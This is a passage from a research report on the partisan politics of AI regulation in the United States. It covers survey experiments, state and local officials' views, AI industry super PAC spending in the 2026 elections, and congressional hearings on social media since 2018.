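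Blaming Republicans did not move Democrats more than blaming their own side, which suggests that they did not treat the question as a partisan one. That is encouraging for people who want to keep AI out of party competition, though the result comes from a time when neither party was campaigning on AI. Party also mattered less than the subject in a related experiment by the same researchers, which had 1,985 participants and named no party. Support for a halt was 29 percent in the control group and 38 percent among those who read about deception. With about 497 people in each group, the margin of error on that 9-point difference is roughly 6 points. However, the experiments used stories about misconduct rather than endorsements, so no participant learned where a party stood on AI rules.

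DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied the political reputation of AI systems themselves in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. In December 2025 and January 2026, they had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT's task was to change the person's mind truthfully in three rounds. Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw a blank screen, and another quarter read that AI models have biases in no particular direction. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. Half of this last group also read about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with Trump or Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker, whichever was from the opposing party.

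On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group and by 0.86 in the group that saw the photograph. The warning therefore removed 28 percent of the model's persuasive effect (0.34/1.20), and the milder warning removed 23 percent. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 percent. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats.

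In the transcripts, participants who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. They were also less willing to have politicians use AI to gather information about policy.

The same could happen to a government body that tests AI models. If one party persuades its voters that CAISI works for the other party, CAISI's findings may convince fewer of those voters, although ChatGPT kept most of its persuasive effect despite the warnings. The comparison is loose, since people can argue with a chatbot but will mostly hear about a test result from the news. It is also partly reasonable to discount advice from a source with skewed training data.

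*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) is another experiment, registered in August and planned for 600 to 800 people. Some participants reflect on their economic identity and others on their cultural identity. The experiment then compares their views on AI policy and how they divide $100 among organizations dealing with AI's effects. The registration includes no results. The experiment may help explain which existing loyalties people apply to AI, but it doesn't involve endorsements.

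### How far the results apply to AI safety rules

None of the three AI experiments tested how people react when told that a party or its leader supports or opposes an AI safety rule. The best evidence on how voters would react comes from other issues, and how well it applies to AI depends on the rule and on who endorses it.

Mandatory safety testing is a form of regulation, which Republicans usually oppose. If Trump endorsed it, he would be taking an unusual position for his party, and in the Barber and Pope data such cues had their largest effect on Republicans who didn't care about the issue. AI is a low priority for most voters, so his endorsement could change many of their opinions. If he opposed testing, the same data suggest that Republicans who care about AI would change their opinions most and the indifferent ones hardly at all. However, the party's position on AI is less settled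 than its position on the minimum wage, so voters may not see either cue as unusual.

These results also bear on whether Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September 2026 changed Republicans' minds about the pace of AI. The share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast was about 16 points lower in AP-NORC's poll late that month than in YouGov's four months earlier. The largest effect Barber and Pope found for a conservative cue, 0.18, would lower that share by 9 points if people switched sides and by 18 if they only moved to "don't know." A cue could therefore produce a fall of about 16 points, but that is near the top of the range, and everyone in an experiment reads the cue, while many Republicans probably never heard what Trump had said. Some heard it many times, which could have a larger effect than a single sentence in a survey, but differences between the two polls probably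 account for part of the fall.

The moderation experiments apply best to rules about what chatbots may say. A dispute over whether a model should refuse to repeat false claims about an election closely resembles the one Appel and colleagues studied, and Republicans would probably be quicker than Democrats to call the refusal censorship. Testing whether a model can break into a power grid doesn't restrict anyone's speech, so there is less reason to expect the same partisan gap. A bill that combines speech rules with this kind of testing could bring the moderation dispute into frontier safety.

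A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask Republicans and Democrats whether they support mandatory safety testing before release, telling one group that Trump supports it, another that he opposes it, and a third nothing about his position. As in 2018, they could use real statements for both cues, since Trump has both dismissed warnings about AI and signed an agreement with AI companies that includes outside audits. The experiment would need more people than most AI polls have. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in Republican support to 64 percent from the 72 percent reported by the AI Policy Institute, researchers would need about 530 Republicans in each group, or nearly 1,600 in all. Also varying the strength of the arguments, as Druckman and colleagues did, would take several times as many.

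Timing is a harder problem. The control group is supposed to answer without a cue, so if people in it already know Trump's view, the measured effect will be too small. Each campaign ad or presidential post about AI makes this more likely. Researchers could partly avoid the problem by asking about a rule that no party leader has mentioned yet, such as how long a company must keep its test records.

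## Where lawmakers stand and when AI bills split them

Voters can follow a party's position on AI only after its politicians have taken one, and many lawmakers start without a position on a new subject. Some of the best evidence about this early stage comes from the states. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators and followed AI bills through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022 to learn why some bills passed with votes from both parties while others divided the parties.

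### What state legislators thought

In December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators. About 2 percent, or 129 offices in 44 states, took part. None were in California or Texas. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats. Ninety-six percent said AI needed careful management. Respondents disagreed much more about how to regulate AI and about some of its uses.

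| Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 |
| Would support a law on data privacy | 70 | 61 |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67 | 38 |
| Government should monitor AI and offer incentives, but not formally regulate it | 33 | 53 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in content recommendations | 53 | 48 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28 | 31 |
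| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30 | 18 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51 | 18 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 |

Another 8 percent of Republicans wanted companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support building the government's own AI expertise. That gap weakens the idea that both parties could share a government testing body and argue only about the rules, since a legislature has to pay for the testers first. The parties didn't differ significantly on requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, which 45 percent of all respondents supported.

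The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error on a party difference was roughly 17 points. The 29-point gap over formal regulation is probably real, but it could be from about 12 to 46 points. The parties could also differ by 10 points even where the survey found "no significant difference." Legislators who answer an email about AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

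The researchers also ran a principal component analysis, which reduces many related answers to a few underlying dimensions, on the answers of the 91 respondents who had completed 12 key questions. The main dimension, which accounted for 54 percent of the variation, ran from favoring innovation to favoring ethics and regulation. Party was only weakly related to this dimension but was part of the second, which accounted for 21 percent. A state legislator's party was therefore a poor guide to their general attitude to AI in early 2022.

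### Four triggers, and five votes

Jacobson and colleagues propose that four features of a bill can set off a party split:

- The *problem definition* is what the sponsors say is wrong. A new problem, such as software that nobody can inspect, divides the parties less than an old one they already fight about, such as racial discrimination.
- The *policy tool* is what the bill would make people do. Republicans accept a duty to notify someone more readily than a formal rule with a regulator behind it.
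- The *stakeholders* are the groups that take part. Academics can reassure both parties, whereas a contest between businesses and civil rights groups pushes each party toward its usual allies.
- The *policy subsystem* is the established area to which the bill belongs, such as policing or insurance, with its own lobbyists, committees and old quarrels.

AI could belong to many policy areas, so a bill's sponsors can look for one with less partisan conflict. The researchers call this "subsystem shopping."

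Idaho's 2019 bill concerned pretrial risk assessment, in which software scores defendants to help a court decide whom to release before trial. It originally required proof that the software was free of bias. In committee, one representative denied that racial bias existed in these systems, and a lawyer for the state's criminal defense attorneys called it "a theoretical potential problem" compared with the unfairness of cash bail. The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, then argued for transparency instead, saying that people should be able to see inside the "black box" whatever they thought about bias. The bill narrowly got out of committee. Chaney then dropped the bias requirement but kept a rule that opened the software's records to the public, with no exception for trade secrets, and the bill passed unanimously.

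The bill had support for reasons other than transparency. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, helped draft it. Those companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, so they had a commercial reason to want rules for the software. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union won over some skeptical legislators by describing a lawsuit over an algorithm that Idaho had used in its Medicaid program. Republicans dominated the legislature, so much of the disagreement Chaney had to overcome was among Republicans.

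Illinois legislators were more divided over AI in hiring in 2021 than in 2019. A 2019 bill required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze their video interviews. It had no debate in its House committee, two representatives of the Chamber of Commerce registered their support, and both parties voted for it. Under a 2021 amendment, employers that relied only on AI to decide whom to interview in person would have to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state. The amendment had no means of enforcement, and a Republican representative defended it as "dipping our toe in the water," but a small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. Because the amendment introduced both race and a reporting duty, it is impossible to tell from the votes which one caused the opposition.

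Colorado's 2021 insurance law passed on a party-line vote. It dealt with discrimination against protected groups in insurance pricing and required insurers to test their own systems and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two agents opposed the bill or wanted major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified.

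A year later, Colorado legislators considered a bill to stop police and public schools from acquiring more facial recognition technology while a working group developed a policy. Six academics testified, all in favor. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, one from a security trade association and one from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police. The police were divided, and the association of police chiefs wanted a pause. Republicans were also divided, and some who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one.

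### How well the triggers explain the votes

The policy tool is the weakest of the four explanations. Some Republicans voted for Colorado's facial recognition law, which imposed an outright pause, but none voted for its insurance law, which called for companies to test themselves. Problem definition explains the splits better, since the two most divisive measures were both about discrimination. But discrimination also came up in the facial recognition debate, alongside other concerns, without producing a party-line vote.

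A simpler explanation fits the five votes about as well. Republicans opposed AI bills that put a burden on private businesses.

| Measure | Who had to do something new | Position of organized business | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, pretrial software | Courts and their software suppliers | The bail industry was in favor | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, video interviews | Employers, who had to notify applicants | Chamber of Commerce in favor | Bipartisan |
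| Illinois 2021, reports on race | Employers, who had to collect and send data | Some legislators objected on behalf of small firms | Bipartisan, with some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Insurers | Strongly opposed | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Police and public schools | Two opponents from the security industry | Bipartisan, with Republicans divided |

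Five votes are too few to show which of at least five possible explanations is right. The researchers also studied only bills that became law, which left out any that failed because the parties split. This makes the states look more cooperative than they were.

Jacobson and colleagues call some of the agreement they found "pseudo-consensus." Democrats may vote for a weak bill because it is all they can get and they hope to strengthen it later, while Republicans may vote for it to prevent a stronger one. Mary Flowers, a Democratic representative in Illinois, worried that the 2019 law would give employers cover to use AI without preventing discrimination. If each party supports a bill as a step in a different direction, their agreement will probably break down over the next bill, as it partly did in Illinois. Agreement on a federal reporting law for frontier AI could break down in the same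 way when its sponsors later seek penalties.

### From algorithms to frontier models

States passed 19 measures specifically about AI between 2019 and 2022, by the researchers' count. Only six regulated anything, and none were about frontier models. The other 13 set up studies, built up the government's expertise or encouraged the use of AI. California asked local agencies to report on jobs lost to AI, New York created a commission, Texas encouraged its agencies to consider using AI, and Utah set up a technology program in its universities. Little can be learned about party conflict from these 13 measures because they restricted nobody.

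New York's later Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Alex Bores co-sponsored as a state assemblyman, is closer to frontier safety. It makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Three of the four triggers suggest that Republicans could support such a law. The problem is new, the tool is mostly transparency, and frontier AI does not yet belong to a policy area with a long partisan history. The exception is the fourth trigger, stakeholders. Clearview AI had little lobbying experience and few allies in 2022, but AI developers and their investors now have money and professional lobbyists, and they have campaigned against laws like New York's.

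Votes on such laws can therefore distinguish between the explanations better than the early cases do. If most Republicans in a legislature supported a reporting duty that well-organized AI companies opposed, that would count against the idea that Republicans simply side with business. It would support the idea that a new problem and a mild regulatory tool can keep a bill bipartisan. If Republicans opposed a duty to report incidents as firmly as they would oppose a power to block a model's release, the choice of tool would hardly matter. The comparison works best in states where Republicans hold enough seats to affect the outcome. In California, Democrats can pass a bill without Republican votes, so Republicans can vote no without having to bargain. Democrats in Texas are in the same position.

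Research covering more bills suggests that party doesn't affect individual legislators and whole states in the same way. A 2024 study by Parinandi and colleagues, cited by Jacobson and colleagues, found that a legislator's party and ideology mattered increasingly in votes on AI bills. But one-party control of the whole state government didn't explain which states adopted AI laws. Unemployment and inflation explained adoption better. Republican states were evidently passing AI laws too, even as Republican legislators became more likely to vote against some of them.

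### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Most politicians in the United States hold local office. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials in counties, cities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. They surveyed 524 officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

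The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, with increases from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The president was a Democrat both times, so Republican officials became more supportive of regulation while Democrats would have been in charge of it. ChatGPT and the publicity around it are a more likely cause of the increase, although Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other events of that year.

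The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16, but convergence is only plausible, not established. If the samples were simple random ones, the margin of error on that change would be about 11 points, smaller than the drop itself. However, the researchers' regression found no significant difference in how much the parties had moved. It used the full five-point scale of answers, adjusted for traits such as age and education, and corrected for the large number of tests. Each survey also drew a new sample, so some of the change may come from who answered.

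Republican and Democratic officials expected AI to have similar effects. Most officials expected more surveillance (83 percent) and more misinformation (69 percent). Like the state legislators, they differed by party over remedies. Republicans were significantly less supportive than Democrats of 13 of the 15 policies in the survey, including rules to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair," which 72 percent of all officials supported. The two exceptions were stricter data privacy rules, which 80 percent supported, and a ban on police use of facial recognition, which more officials opposed than supported. Privacy legislation also had the most support among state legislators, so it is the most reliable common ground in these surveys.

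Only 30 percent of the local officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52 percent did not. Politicians who know little about a subject have more reason to rely on their party's position than those who have studied it and made up their minds, so a strong cue from their party in 2023 might have changed many of the officials' views.

### Members of Congress

By June 2026, the NOTUS database listed most of the Republicans it covered as positive about AI and most of the Democrats as critical. Anusha Mathur, who assigned the labels, usually counted members as critical if they had made skeptical statements about AI or sponsored a bill for more safeguards, such as the GUARDRAILS Act, which would preserve the states' power to regulate AI. Mathur counted members as positive if they had argued for deregulation to advance AI. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, for example, had called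 for changes to the permit system so that companies could build AI infrastructure faster.

The labels therefore combine attitudes to AI with attitudes to regulation. A senator who uses AI every day, expects it to cure diseases and wants the government to test frontier models could end up among the critics. Someone who wants faster permits for power lines may or may not want those tests. The database is good evidence that Democrats in Congress talk about safeguards and Republicans talk about growth, but it can't predict a vote on a particular safety rule. Some AI measures have passed almost unanimously, and none of the Republicans Mathur interviewed opposed all regulation. Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, described a difference of degree, with Democrats wanting "a heavier hand" and Republicans something "more permissive."

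The database also covers fewer than half of the 535 members. Of those it covers, ten gave interviews, 38 sent statements, and Mathur inferred the views of the rest from what they had said or sponsored. Members who have said nothing about AI are missing, and a bill's sponsors would particularly want to know about them because they are the most likely to be undecided.

Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that much of the cooperation he saw on arriving in Congress in 2023 had "ground to a halt," and blamed Trump's hands-off approach in 2025. Vince Fong, a California Republican, also said the president had shaped his party's view, but he approved. If they are right, lawmakers respond to party leaders much as voters do in experiments. But two politicians' recollections are weak evidence, and Republicans in Congress had their own reasons to oppose regulation.

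*What Washington Says About AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, looks more directly at frontier AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match humans at most intellectual work. The essay's author used Anthropic's model Claude to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress, and Claude found no substantial statements from 151 of them. An OpenAI model then scored the statements on how seriously the member took AGI, how worried they were about a threat to humanity, and how far they saw AI as a race with China. The author compared the scores with each member's ideology.

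Taking AGI seriously had no obvious relationship to party. The essay names 21 members of Congress who did: ten Democrats, the independent Bernie Sanders, and ten Republicans. By its descriptions, ten of the 11 on the Democratic side were at least somewhat concerned about safety, as were four of the Republicans, including Josh Hawley and, less certainly, Dan Crenshaw of Texas. The other six Republicans mainly feared that China would win the AI race. Evidence of rapid progress could therefore drive these members further apart, since those who fear losing control of AI would want to slow down and those who fear China would want to speed up.

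The author calls the scores noisy, and checked many of Claude's quotations but only some of the scores. There are also so few members at the worried end that a few people can affect the results. Three of the Democrats the essay rates among the strongest on safety have technical backgrounds: Bill Foster is a physicist, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's in machine learning. Their views may come more from their training than from their party. Public statements also go out of date. The essay describes Elissa Slotkin as mostly worried about China, but by late 2026 Slotkin was proposing a joint committee of Congress on AI. One reader who works in politics added that a member can sincerely express concern about a danger and then vote against every bill to reduce it, because every bill has some flaw to use as an excuse.

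### Rival money from the AI industry

Two networks of super PACs with opposite views on AI rules spent heavily in 2026, and each supported both Republicans and Democrats. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future started in August 2025, funded mainly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It opposes policies that it thinks would stifle innovation or help China, and it prefers national standards to state laws. Its rival, Public First, started a few months later and wants stronger rules. According to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First's nonprofit arm, which received $20 million from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the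 Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections, but that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

Each network has one super PAC for Democratic races and another for Republican ones. Leading the Future gave its two affiliates $10 million each in the second quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). The ads suited each party's voters. The Democratic affiliate, Think Big, praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA," Trump's political movement (Koltai, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, 2026). In Texas, an ad called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior." The Republican affiliate, American Mission, spent about $750,000 supporting Gober.

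PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* adds up federal filings through November 11, 2026. The table separates Alex Bores's race from the other Democratic races, which assumes that Public First's Democratic affiliate paid for all the network's spending on Bores.

| Network | Spending on Bores | Democratic affiliate's other spending | Republican affiliate's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (lighter rules) | $8.2 million against | $11.5 million | $16.3 million |
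| Public First (stronger rules) | $15.0 million for | $3.9 million | $7.9 million |

Apart from the Bores race, both networks spent more through their Republican affiliates. Republicans controlled Congress, so donors may just have wanted influence with the party in power. Public First also had a reason to help Republicans who favor AI rules, since a federal law needs Republican votes. Either way, the donors didn't treat AI regulation as a contest between the parties. But practically all of Leading the Future's spending against candidates was against Bores, a Democrat. In July, Citation Needed had found that a third of the network's spending had gone to oppose Democrats and none to oppose Republicans.

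These totals are probably too low. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, says the network sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog group considers a violation of disclosure rules. Meta funds its own super PACs, mostly for state elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies and their leading figures gave over $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. The center campaigns for tighter limits on political money, and its estimate includes money the groups had not yet spent.

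### The Bores primary

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee almost always wins. An early ad against him argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules." By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, somewhat less than PaidForPolitics counted. Sledge's figure is 42 percent of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all the primaries.

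Bores lost to Micah Lasher on June 23. The result gives only limited support to either the industry's critics or its allies. The defeat of a candidate Leading the Future had targeted may discourage other candidates from writing AI bills. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the technology industry's political spending, told NPR before the vote that this was the purpose of the spending, because one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law. However, the side that wanted stronger rules spent nearly twice as much as its opponents and still lost. Bores said afterwards that the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI."

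The primary also can't show how the issue divides the parties, because only Democrats were running. The main conflict was between two groups of companies and investors, one around OpenAI and the other around Anthropic.

### What the midterm results can show

After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group critical of corporate money in politics, thinks the companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centers and AI. They may have concluded that their support would hurt a candidate in a close race. But a donor who mainly wants access to members of Congress has good reason to prefer safe seats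 in any year, because the candidates there are sure to win.

That preference makes win rates misleading. Fairshake, a network funded by the cryptocurrency industry and a model for the AI groups, boasted that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) divided the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were favored and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The overall rate therefore mostly reflects how many safe seats Fairshake chose. PaidForPolitics calculated that 69 percent of Leading the Future's money in general election races with a declared winner went to winning candidates, compared with 77 percent of Public First's. Those percentages also depend on how many safe seats each group chose, and Public First's covers only $1.1 million.

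In races where money might have made a difference, the industry did badly. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. American Mission had spent $2.3 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate there. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win key races.

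The national swing to the Democrats makes such claims hard to test. Many Republicans without AI industry support also lost in November, so the defeat of those who had it doesn't show that voters rejected the industry or its views on regulation. A fairer comparison would match each Republican who had AI money with one who didn't, in a district that had voted similarly in earlier elections. If the candidates with AI money did worse, that would be some evidence of a backlash, but not conclusive evidence, because the groups chose whom to support and may have avoided weak candidates or helped threatened ones.

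Many voters also didn't know that AI was involved. If an ad about fighting MAGA influenced someone's vote, that vote doesn't show what they think about model testing. And a voter could reject a candidate for supporting a local data center without having any view on frontier safety.

The results show that tens of millions of dollars could not protect the industry's preferred candidates in a bad year for their party. This may weaken the threat that White described, because a Republican thinking of sponsoring a safety bill has seen AI money fail to save several colleagues. But Leading the Future will begin the next campaign with money left over. Members in safe seats also still have to worry about primaries, where fewer people vote and the network spent most of its money in 2026.

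AI companies also lobby between elections. In 2025, before most of the campaign spending began, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying Congress. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $1.02 million. From January 2027, researchers can compare the votes on AI bills of members each network supported with those of similar members of the same party. If the two groups vote alike, the networks probably bought less influence than their donors or critics believed.

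## Congress and social media since 2018

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, testified to Congress eight times between 2018 and 2024. Members of both parties told him repeatedly that they would regulate his industry. Congress passed several narrow laws, but no general law on privacy, content moderation or the design of social media platforms.

### The first hearings

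The first two hearings took place on April 10 and 11, 2018, after Facebook admitted that Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, might have obtained the data of 87 million users. Zuckerberg answered questions for about ten hours, first from 44 senators and then from a House committee. Most members asked about privacy, on which the parties had no firm positions. Two weeks later, Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a privacy bill, which never got a vote. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, but the hearings had little to do with the fine because the commission had opened its investigation before Zuckerberg testified.

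Republicans were already complaining in 2018 that social media companies suppressed conservatives. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked that year whether Facebook did so. Platformer's *A Section 230 hearing goes awry* recalls that House Republicans held a hearing the same month about the treatment of Diamond and Silk, two conservative video bloggers. Cruz led a Senate hearing on alleged censorship in April 2019, and giga.law noted that Democrats had long called the charge a hoax and a distraction. The charge came up again at a House antitrust hearing in July 2020. According to The Markup (2020), Republicans spent considerable time asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about defense contracts and content moderation, while Democrats concentrated on how Google treated its competitors.

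### The October 2020 hearing

On October 28, 2020, six days before the presidential election, the Senate Commerce Committee questioned Zuckerberg, Pichai and Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey. Roll Call's *Senators criticize social media executives, and each other* (2020) reported that the committee's Republican leaders had billed the hearing as a discussion of changes to Section 230. Senators asked more than 120 questions in nearly four hours, according to giga.law's *Republicans Blast Tech CEOs for Censorship While Democrats Cite 'Sham'*.

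Benton Institute's *Does Section 230's Sweeping Immunity Enable Big Tech Bad Behavior?* counts the questions each party asked. Republicans asked 81, and 69 of those (85 percent) were about censorship and the politics of the employees who moderate content. Democrats asked 48, mostly about misinformation on the election and the pandemic. Democrats asked fewer partly because some of them refused to ask any.

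Republicans were angry that Twitter had blocked a New York Post article suggesting that Joe Biden had ties to corruption in Ukraine. Twitter reversed its decision a day after the article came out, according to Fortune (2020). Newsy reported that Cruz spent all of his time at a Senate hearing on the article and asked Dorsey "who the hell elected you." Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the hearing a sham. CNN's *Two words describe the Senate's latest Big Tech hearing* criticized the hearing for barely touching on policy and noted that no authoritative independent research had found systematic bias against conservatives. John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who now leads the Senate, conceded that the companies' secret algorithms made bias impossible to prove or disprove.

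Senators also chose which exchanges to publicize. The Office of Senator Ron Johnson's *Johnson Presses Tech CEOs on Inherent Bias, Impact on American Politics* (2020) presented the hearing as an inquiry into the companies' selective enforcement of their rules. The Office of Senator Tom Udall's *During Big Tech Hearing, Udall Presses CEOs* (2020) focused on Russian interference. Both men evidently wanted voters to see them fighting for their side, but they may also have believed what they said. A senator would ask Dorsey the same question whether he feared foreign interference or only wanted to look worried about it. The hearing's date doesn't show whether the senators were sincere either. It suited a campaign, but the Post article was only two weeks old, and a sincere critic would also have wanted answers quickly.

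A hearing transcript is good evidence of which harms members raised, whom they blamed and whether they discussed a remedy. Their motives are easier to judge when a position requires them to give something up. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230. Congress overrode the veto by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, with most Republicans in both chambers voting to override. Changing Section 230 evidently mattered less to most of them than passing a defense bill. Cruz and Hawley voted to sustain the veto, which suggests that they cared more about the issue, though siding with Trump was also popular with Republican voters.

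CNN judged many of these hearings "worthless," but made an exception for the antitrust hearing of July 2020, which revealed internal messages between executives. The House subcommittee had spent a year collecting documents before calling the witnesses. Republicans and Democrats pursued different subjects there too, so preparation probably mattered more than agreement between the parties. The Justice Department sued Google that October, but it had been investigating the company since 2019.

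### Why neither party could change Section 230

Section 230 protects platforms both when they leave posts up and when they remove them in good faith. Democrats complained that platforms removed too little, so they wanted to narrow the protection for leaving posts up. In 2021, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and two colleagues proposed allowing more lawsuits over paid content, harassment and civil rights violations. Republicans wanted to narrow the protection for removing posts because they thought platforms removed too much. A bill that Hawley introduced in 2019 would have ended large platforms' immunity unless they convinced the Federal Trade Commission that they were politically neutral.

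Companies remove more posts when they fear lawsuits over what they leave up, and fewer when they fear lawsuits over removals. Each party's remedy would have made the other party's problem worse, and neither party had 60 votes in the Senate. Trump and Biden both called for revoking Section 230 in 2020 but agreed on little else about it. In May 2024 the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee and its senior Democrat proposed ending Section 230 after 2025, hoping the deadline would force Congress to agree on a replacement, but Congress did not pass the proposal.

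Repealing Section 230 would also have done less than either party hoped. Most false claims about elections or vaccines are legal, so lawsuits over them would usually have failed anyway. The First Amendment also protects many of a platform's decisions about what to carry, as the Supreme Court explained in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). After repeal, platforms would probably have removed more posts that carried a legal risk, such as those accusing named people of crimes, which would have left Republicans who complained of censorship worse off.

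Some lawmakers tried to avoid the disagreement over how much lawful speech platforms should remove. Schatz and Thune sponsored a bill that left that question aside. It would have made large platforms explain their moderation policies and quickly remove illegal content, and it would have given the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission more freedom to bring civil claims. The bill never reached the Senate floor. Roll Call's *Section 230 changes will be elusive despite pressure on tech CEOs* describes the parties' opposing grievances as a key obstacle to such bills, but it also reports that industry groups withheld their full support and that Google and Twitter wanted to keep the liability shield intact. Since the bill had a senior sponsor from each party and avoided their main disagreement, party conflict only partly explains its failure.

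### Children as a shared complaint

Republicans began to shift their focus in March 2021, when Zuckerberg, Pichai and Dorsey appeared before two House subcommittees in their first hearing since Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on January 6. Democrats asked whether the platforms shared responsibility for the attack, and only Dorsey said yes, with qualifications. Republicans hardly mentioned the attack, and they talked less about bias than before and more about children, according to MPR News' *5 takeaways from Big Tech's misinformation hearing*. Bill Johnson, an Ohio Republican, compared social media to giving children "a lit cigarette." Some Democrats had similar worries, especially about Facebook's plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Zuckerberg replied that the research on social media and mental health was not "conclusive."

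Seven months later, on October 5, 2021, former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Haugen had copied thousands of pages of the company's internal documents, including some of its research, and given them to Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*. In one internal survey, about a third of teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies said that Instagram made the feeling worse. Such answers can't prove that Instagram caused harm, but they gave the company reason to look into it.

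Haugen also gave senators an approach to regulation that didn't require them to agree first on which posts were false. Much of the testimony concerned how Facebook's software chose which posts to show people, and Haugen wanted platforms to be liable for those choices. In February 2022 Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which dealt with platform design. KOSA is the clearest case of a social media hearing leading to a major bill.

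On January 31, 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned the heads of Meta, TikTok, Snap, X and Discord about the sexual exploitation of children. Parents in the audience held photographs of children who had died or suffered abuse. Under pressure from Hawley, Zuckerberg stood and apologized to the families. The heads of Snap and X endorsed KOSA.

The committee had approved several child-protection bills before the hearing. One, which became law in May 2024, requires platforms to report suspected child trafficking and the enticement of children, and to keep the evidence for longer. Another, the STOP CSAM (child sexual abuse material) Act, would let victims sue platforms. The committee had approved it unanimously, but the full Senate didn't vote on it.

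### Three laws that passed

The table compares the three best-known social media laws since 2018 with KOSA.

| Measure | House vote | Senate vote | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-trafficking exception to Section 230 | 388–25, February 27, 2018 | 97–2, March 21, 2018 | April 11, 2018 |
| TikTok law | 360–58, April 20, 2024 | 79–18, April 23, 2024 | April 24, 2024 |
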